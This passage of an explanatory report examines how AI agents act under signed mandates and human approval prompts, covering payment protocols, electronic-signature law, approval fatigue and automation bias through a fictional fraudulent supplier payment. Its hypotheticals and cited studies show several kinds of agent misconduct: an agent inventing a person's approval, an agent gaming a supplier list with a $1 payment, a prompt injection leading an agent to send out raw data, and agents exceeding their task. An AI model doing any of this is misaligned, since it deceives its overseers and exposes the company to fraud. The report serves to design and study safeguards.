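The last case shows why doing nothing isn't always the safe default. If an attacker is copying files at 3 a.m., waiting for an administrator to wake up gives the attacker time to copy more. The company should decide beforehand what the service may do on its own, and prefer reversible steps, such as a temporary lock.

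Some companies might accept a rule such as "pay at 5 p.m. unless the manager objects". This rule can be fair if the manager agreed to it and received the notice. The payments service can't assume she received the notice, because either agent could have failed to pass it on.

### How a mandate works

A mandate lets the manager make some decisions before she leaves. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design, dated November 2026, in which a person signs limits for an agent and a service checks every action against them. The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware. The agent can request a signature but can't read the keys.

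Setting up a mandate with the payments service would go like this:

1. The software that launches the agent asks the service to register it. The service replies with a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this service only, with an attestation that covers the nonce.
3. It shows the manager a draft mandate in plain language, on the computer or on her phone.
4. She signs the mandate with her passkey. The passkey's challenge is the hash of the mandate, so existing phones and security keys can do this without modification.
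5. The service checks the attestation, her signature and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key. It can later revoke that key without closing her account.

The mandate names the agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take and an expiry time. It also lists actions that need her fresh approval and states whether the agent may delegate. In simplified form, with invented field names, hers might be:

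```json
{
  "agent_key": "(fingerprint of the agent's public key)",
  "services": ["https://payments.example"],
  "actions": [
    { "type": "payment.release", "currency": "USD",
      "max": "5000.00", "payees": "known suppliers" }
  ],
  "needs_fresh_approval": ["supplier.add"],
  "may_delegate": true,
  "expires_at": "2026-10-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

When the agent tries to pay somebody, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a description of the action. The signature also covers the service's address, a fresh challenge, the hash of the mandate and two flags. The flag `mb` indicates that the agent is acting within its mandate. The flag `ha` indicates that a human approved this specific action, and the manager's own signature has to accompany it.

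The payments service compares the action with the mandate and, if the action needs fresh approval, checks her signature, so it doesn't have to trust either flag. If she doesn't reply, there is no signature, and the service stops the action by denying the agent access.

The service can check a limit only if it has the information to do so. It can easily check a $5,000 maximum, but it needs a list to check for "known suppliers". If the service counted anyone the company had paid before, the agent could send Harrow $1 to make it a known supplier and then send the $4,800. The company should lock the list when the manager signs, or keep it somewhere the agent can't edit it.

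An agent may pass on part of its authority if its mandate allows it. For example, the accounts agent could give the purchasing agent a child mandate for payments up to $2,000 until Friday. A child mandate can't add services or actions, last longer than its parent or allow weaker protection for the keys. Every agent in the chain also needs its own attested key. No agent in the chain can have more authority than the manager gave the first one.

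Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of speed or ease of use. The security analysis is also informal. On an ordinary computer, the authenticator has to use software to work out which program requested a signature, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. No one knows whether people would read a draft mandate more carefully than other prompts.

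### A $5,000 limit for known suppliers

The finance manager's mandate does not cover the $4,800 Harrow payment because Harrow is a new supplier, even though the amount is below the $5,000 limit. If the authenticator set the `mb` flag anyway, the payments service would not find Harrow on the list and should reject the request.

If the manager had included new suppliers in the mandate, the agent would be allowed to make the payment. It still couldn't answer the payments service's request for a person's approval of this supplier, because permission to pay doesn't let the agent report that a person has approved.

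She could sign a broader mandate that also names the answer, for example "answer first-payment questions from this service, for office suppliers, up to $5,000". That would establish her permission, but the payments service also has to agree to accept such answers. As with any mandate, the answers would show who is accountable for the payment but couldn't replace a fresh look at Harrow, so the service should accept them only if it needs just accountability.

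A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total. An agent with this mandate could make ten payments of $4,800 to a known supplier in one night. The manager would need to set a separate budget, and the service would have to keep a running total.

### Purchases with the user present or absent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, has standard fields for several of these limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, reports that Google has donated the protocol to it and that version 0.2 supports payments with no human present.

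AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a pair of mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. Each mandate can be "open", meaning it sets limits, or "closed", meaning it covers one final purchase.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final purchase and payment | Limits on a future purchase |
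| Who signs the closed mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the seller and payment companies check | The user's signature on this purchase | The agent's signature, the user's signature on the open mandates, and whether the purchase is within the limits |

In both cases, the user approves on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

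The manager's limit would need two constraints in the open payment mandate:

```json
[
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 500000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier_12", "name": "Northgate Paper" } ] }
]
```

The payee has to be on the list, so the payment to Harrow fails. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 500000 means $5,000. But one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, so a developer could easily misread the unit and set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. AP2 also has a budget constraint for repeated payments, which works only if whoever checks it keeps track of earlier spending.

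A purchase can move from one mode to the other. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, a seller or payment company can return the error `unresolved_constraint`, which brings the user back to approve the final purchase. A seller can also require this approval if it isn't sure it can supply what the user wanted. For Harrow, the agent would have to wait until the manager landed, but it would have the reason for the wait and the information to show her.

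An AP2 signature doesn't always prove that the user approved, because in one of AP2's trust models the "user" key belongs to the company that provides the agent. The seller then has to trust that company's report of the approval, just as the payments service has to trust a gateway that signs for the manager. AP2's current specification also doesn't define how one agent can delegate its authority to another. If the manager's open mandates name the accounts agent's key, the vendor's purchasing agent can't sign under them.

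### Labelling an automated answer honestly

An agent that answers under a mandate needs a way to say so. MCP's "accept" doesn't provide one, since it reports a user's explicit approval. The payments service could put the `answeredBy` field described earlier in its form, with others for the parties and the mandate:

```json
{
  "action": "accept",
  "content": {
    "release": true,
    "answeredBy": "software",
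    "actor": "purchasing-agent",
    "onBehalfOf": "finance-manager",
    "mandate": "sha256:(hash of the mandate)"
  }
}
```

The word "accept" would still be inaccurate, but the rest of the reply would correct it. A cleaner design would have the agent send the mandate with its original call, so that software would not have to answer a question meant for a person. The service could then check the payment against the limits and send a question only if the payment fell outside them.

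The service can require less proof for the label "software" than for the label "human". An agent gains little by claiming that software answered when a person did, because that claim normally leads to stricter treatment. Claiming that a person answered when software did could get a payment released, so the service should require proof that a person answered, such as the manager's signature. The service should also require proof for the label "software" if it comes with a mandate, since the mandate can release money too.

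OAuth, the standard behind many logins between services, makes a related distinction. Ganesan explains that its token exchange can produce a token that identifies both a subject, on whose behalf someone acts, and an actor, who is acting. For the Harrow payment, the manager would be the subject and the purchasing agent the actor. If the agent used the manager's ordinary login instead, the service's log would contain only her name, and an auditor might think she had made the payment herself.

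The token's subject and actor identify the parties but not who made the decision. The subject is the manager and the actor is the agent whether the agent passes on a "yes" the manager typed or invents one. The service still needs something like the `ha` flag with the manager's signature to tell these cases apart.

Okutomi similarly separates the "participant", who holds responsibility, from the "actor", who sends the message. Each recorded reply names both. The receiving system has to take the actor's identity from verified login data and the participant's status from a trusted registry, so an agent can't register itself as a human by claiming to be one. The draft also lets an agent be a participant, so a company that wants a person to be responsible for every payment would have to require a human participant.

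### Agreeing to another agent's terms

Agents also answer on people's behalf when they accept terms of service. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) warns that under a US uniform law on electronic transactions, a contract made by an agent can bind a person who doesn't know about it. The paper proposes that agents keep three kinds of record, which could work with both A2A and MCP.

A PolicyDocument contains the service's terms as numbered clauses, with a version number and a hash. In a ConsentRecord, the calling agent states whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept all the terms, reject them or accept them conditionally. If it accepts conditionally, the service blocks the functions that depend on a disputed clause. An AdherenceEvent then records each attempted action, the clause that applies, the agent's reasoning and its decision to permit the action, deny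 it or escalate.

Kadaboina built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records couldn't show that users understood the terms. An agent can at least read every clause and check the relevant one before each action.

The paper calls the resulting trail "proof of adherence", which is too strong because the agent itself writes that it understood a clause, and a language model's stated reason may not be what led to its decision. An optional signature can show who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since. Kadaboina also checked a formal model of the process. This check establishes, for example, that an agent records a "permit" before each call, but not that it was justified. The paper lists this reliance on the agent's own statements among its limitations.

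The records could still help with the Harrow payment. Suppose a clause in the payments service's terms requires a person to approve every first payment. At 11 p.m. the purchasing agent could cite that clause, record "escalate" and stop. The manager would find the reason in the record when she landed. If the agent instead recorded "permit" and answered "yes" itself, its earlier ConsentRecord could help the company show that the vendor's agent had accepted the rule it broke.

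## Does a proven human approval settle responsibility?

Suppose the payments service holds a valid signature from the finance manager's phone for the $4,800 payment, and two weeks later the company discovers that Harrow Office Supply doesn't exist. The signature may well bind the company to the payment, but whether the manager deserves blame depends on what she could realistically judge when she signed.

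### Electronic agents in US law

US law lets software commit the person or company that uses it. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Both agents in the $4,800 chain fit this definition, although its drafters had simpler systems in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

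Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and "person" includes a company. The commissioners explain in their comments that people act through their tools as well as their employees. They treat a purchase order as the buyer's act whether she signs it by typing her name, an authorised employee signs it for her, or her computer issues it under rules she programmed.

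The fact that nobody looked at the order is therefore no defence. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

E-SIGN, the federal statute in govinfo's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, has a similar rule. A court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So when several companies' agents handle one answer, the payments service has to establish whose agent wrote "accept".

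The service can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how well its security procedure works, so a signature from a registered key would help. *Challenging Electronic Assent*, a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the burden of proof is on the party that wants to enforce the contract. With an ordinary MCP reply, the service could offer little more than the login as evidence.

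Under the uniform act, the effect of a record attributed to a party also depends on the circumstances and on what the parties agreed. If the payments service's terms require a person to approve first payments, an automated "accept" could be the company's act and also breach those terms. Separate banking rules may determine who bears the loss from the transfer.

### Sole control of a signing key in the EU

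The EU's eIDAS regulation grades electronic signatures by how they are made. An "advanced" signature must identify the signatory, link uniquely to her and reveal any later change to the signed data. She must also create it with data, in practice a private key, that she can, with a high level of confidence, use under her "sole control". A "qualified" signature must also meet requirements for the signing device and the certificate, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

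Sole control doesn't require the manager to hold the key. A specialist provider can keep it for her if only she can authorise its use. But a key in a file that the accounts agent can open would fail the test, and a protected key that signs whatever the agent submits would probably fail too. A key that requires her fingerprint for each signature is much more likely to pass. However, the test covers only who can use the key, not whether that person reads what she signs.

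Under eIDAS, a signatory is a natural person, so an agent can't be one. A company can instead put an electronic seal on documents that its software issues. A seal on an automated "accept" would show that the answer came from the company without suggesting that the manager had approved it.

### What follows for the $4,800 payment

If the manager had set the accounts agent to approve orders below $5,000, the agent's approval would probably be the company's act. This case closely resembles the commissioners' example of the computer that orders goods under programmed rules. The company could still argue that it never meant the rule to cover new suppliers, but that dispute would be about the limits of its own tool.

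If software answered without her knowledge, responsibility depends on whose software it was. If an administrator in her own company had installed the script, her ignorance would hardly matter, because the company is the party to the transaction and the script was its tool. But if the vendor's purchasing agent invented the approval, the commissioners' comments suggest that the vendor is responsible, since they attribute a machine's record to whoever operates or programs it. The payments service would then have to show that the company had authorised the vendor to answer on its behalf, or had led the service to believe so. The company hired the vendor to buy equipment, which is poor evidence that the vendor could also approve a new supplier.

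Attribution is easiest to prove if the manager signed the approval herself, though the company could challenge it by showing forgery or fraud. Because she signed for her employer, the payment would ordinarily bind the company and not her personally. Whether the company may discipline her is a separate matter.

| How the answer arose | Is it the company's act under the US uniform act? | Does it carry the manager's eIDAS signature? | What the parties could still dispute |
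|---|---|---|---|
| She automated it | Probably | No, though she may have signed the rule | Whether the rule covered new suppliers, and whether the service's terms allowed an automated answer |
| Her company automated it without telling her | Probably | No | Whether the service's terms allowed it |
| The vendor automated it without telling the company | Only if the vendor had authority to answer | No | Who gave the vendor that authority, if anyone |
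| She signed it | Yes, unless the signature is forged or she lacked authority | Yes, if her key meets the conditions | Whether she could judge what she signed |

### Laws that require more than a signature

These rules can bind a company even if nobody thought about the payment. Two other EU laws set conditions for real human involvement, but neither normally applies to an office-supply purchase.

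Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

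These duties don't apply yet. An amending law moved the start date for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can't avoid the rule by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities calls for a reviewer who considers the relevant information and has the authority and competence to change the decision. If the accounts agent rejected a self-employed designer's application for credit and the manager tapped "confirm" without looking, her signature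 would show that a human took part, but not that her involvement was meaningful.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects both articles to a condition it calls "tracing": responsibility can be attributed only if a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. This requires understanding and authority, two of the six claims behind an accountable answer, as well as a practical ability to change the outcome, and a signature alone can't establish all three.

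### How often people approve

The best published figures on real approval prompts come from Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, since most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

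The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a plan for a whole task than with its separate steps. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence of fatigue. Paid testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, although the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

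Some users choose to stop reviewing altogether. According to the same announcement, 62% of users had either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, though a developer may have good reasons to do this in an isolated test environment.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files; some reports fell into both groups. Because the study looked only at failures, it can't show how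 often review works.

### What a better prompt can change

A prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to her auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw data.

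Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
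| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further benefit of arranging it better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two designs was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). The experiment may also overstate how well all four designs work. Half the requests were malicious, so reviewers had far more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad request a year.

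The request "Release $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply?" doesn't mention that the purchasing agent took the bank account number from an unsolicited email. The manager might have refused if she had known this. A display hash can record the text that her phone was meant to show, but it can't supply the missing fact.

### Automation bias, and where it is weaker

Automation bias can affect even a single decision, unlike fatigue, which comes from too many questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Refusing an approval prompt can also take extra effort,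 for example if one tap pays Harrow but a refusal means a phone call to find another supplier.

The bias also affects professionals. In research summarised by *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. But this influence may not always last. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk assessment tool, then drifted back to their earlier practice.

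*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides more direct counter-evidence. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Studies that did find the bias with similar participants and tasks had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the stronger findings came from online workers with no stake in the task, such as people paid to predict whether a stranger would reoffend.

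The finance manager knows about suppliers and has a reason to protect her company's money, so she may do better than a paid tester. Her expertise would help most when she has time to examine a request. It is less reassuring if she approves dozens of payments between meetings, since the Claude Code users who accepted 97% of their prompts were also doing their own work.

### The moral crumple zone

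The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator can take the blame for the failure of an automated system despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it.

On this view, better signatures could make the manager's position worse. Suppose the Harrow request was her sixtieth that day, her phone showed only a name and an amount, and the purchasing agent's vendor had designed the process to require an answer within five minutes. After the fraud, the vendor could produce cryptographic proof that she approved this exact payment. That proof would be much harder to dispute than a click in a log, but it would not show her workload or the pressure to answer quickly.

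Signatures do at least establish who was asked and, if the system keeps a reliable copy of the screen, what that person was shown. This can protect the manager as well as incriminate her. In a system that requires signatures, if the company blamed her for a "yes" that the accounts agent invented, the absence of her signature would support her denial. If she did sign, the saved text could show that nobody told her the bank account was unverified, which would shift attention to whoever wrote the prompt.

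The second argument is a good reason to keep the record, but not to treat it as settling who is responsible. If the manager saw a clear warning that the account didn't match Harrow's name, had an hour to check and approved anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible. If she had thirty seconds and no way to discover the mismatch, most of the responsibility belongs to those who designed the request and set her workload. An investigator therefore needs other records besides the signature, such as how many requests she received that day, how long she had to answer, what information she could open and what would have happened if she refused.

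Under US law, a system's designer already shares responsibility in one narrow situation. Section 10 of the uniform act lets an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with another party's electronic agent avoid its effect if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions to return what she received, and have gained no benefit from it. The commissioners meant this rule to encourage confirmation screens. It might help a manager who pressed "approve" when she meant "decline", but not one who deliberately approved a payment on bad information.

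Responsibility for a refusal can be unclear too. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the manager refused to pay Harrow, the purchasing agent might buy the same equipment through a reseller that Harrow also controls. Her refusal covered one payment, but she may have meant to reject the whole purchase. A prompt that let her choose between "not this supplier" and "stop buying" would make the agent less likely to misread her.

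### Asking less often

An obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask only about actions that deserve attention. Its cost is that some harmful actions will never reach a person. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that reach her and *r* the share of those that she refuses. Her review then stops this share of all harmful actions:

*c* × *r*

In Anthropic's experiment, *r* was about 5% for tired testers and 17% for fresh ones. If fewer questions kept a reviewer as alert as a fresh tester, asking less often would stop more harm as long as more than about 29% of the harmful actions reached her, since 0.29 × 17% is about 5%. This is only an illustration, because the experiment measured how attention changed within a session, not the effect of fewer prompts. Even if every harmful action reached a fresh tester, 83% would go through.

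Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the remedy more directly. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

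| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules first, then the participant | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. Participants in the second group were still asked about every overreaching action, but they refused slightly fewer of them than the first group did. The third group did worst, although its members had written their own rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

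These results give reason to doubt that people answer better when they are asked less often, but they don't rule it out. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause the fatigue that builds up over a working day. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the third group, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable than if assignment had been fully random. An action outside the original task may also be welcome. In the first group, 88.2% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate.

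Asking only about first payments is a sensible way for the payments service to keep questions rare, but it would miss a fraudster who persuades the company's agent to change the bank account of a long-standing supplier. The service could also ask about changed account details and unusually large orders. Each addition would close a gap but bring back some of the questions that the rule was meant to remove.

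A model that filters the requests can leave gaps too. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. If a filter like this let the Harrow payment through, the manager would have given no approval to examine, and her company would have to look at who chose the filter and decided that it could release money without asking her.
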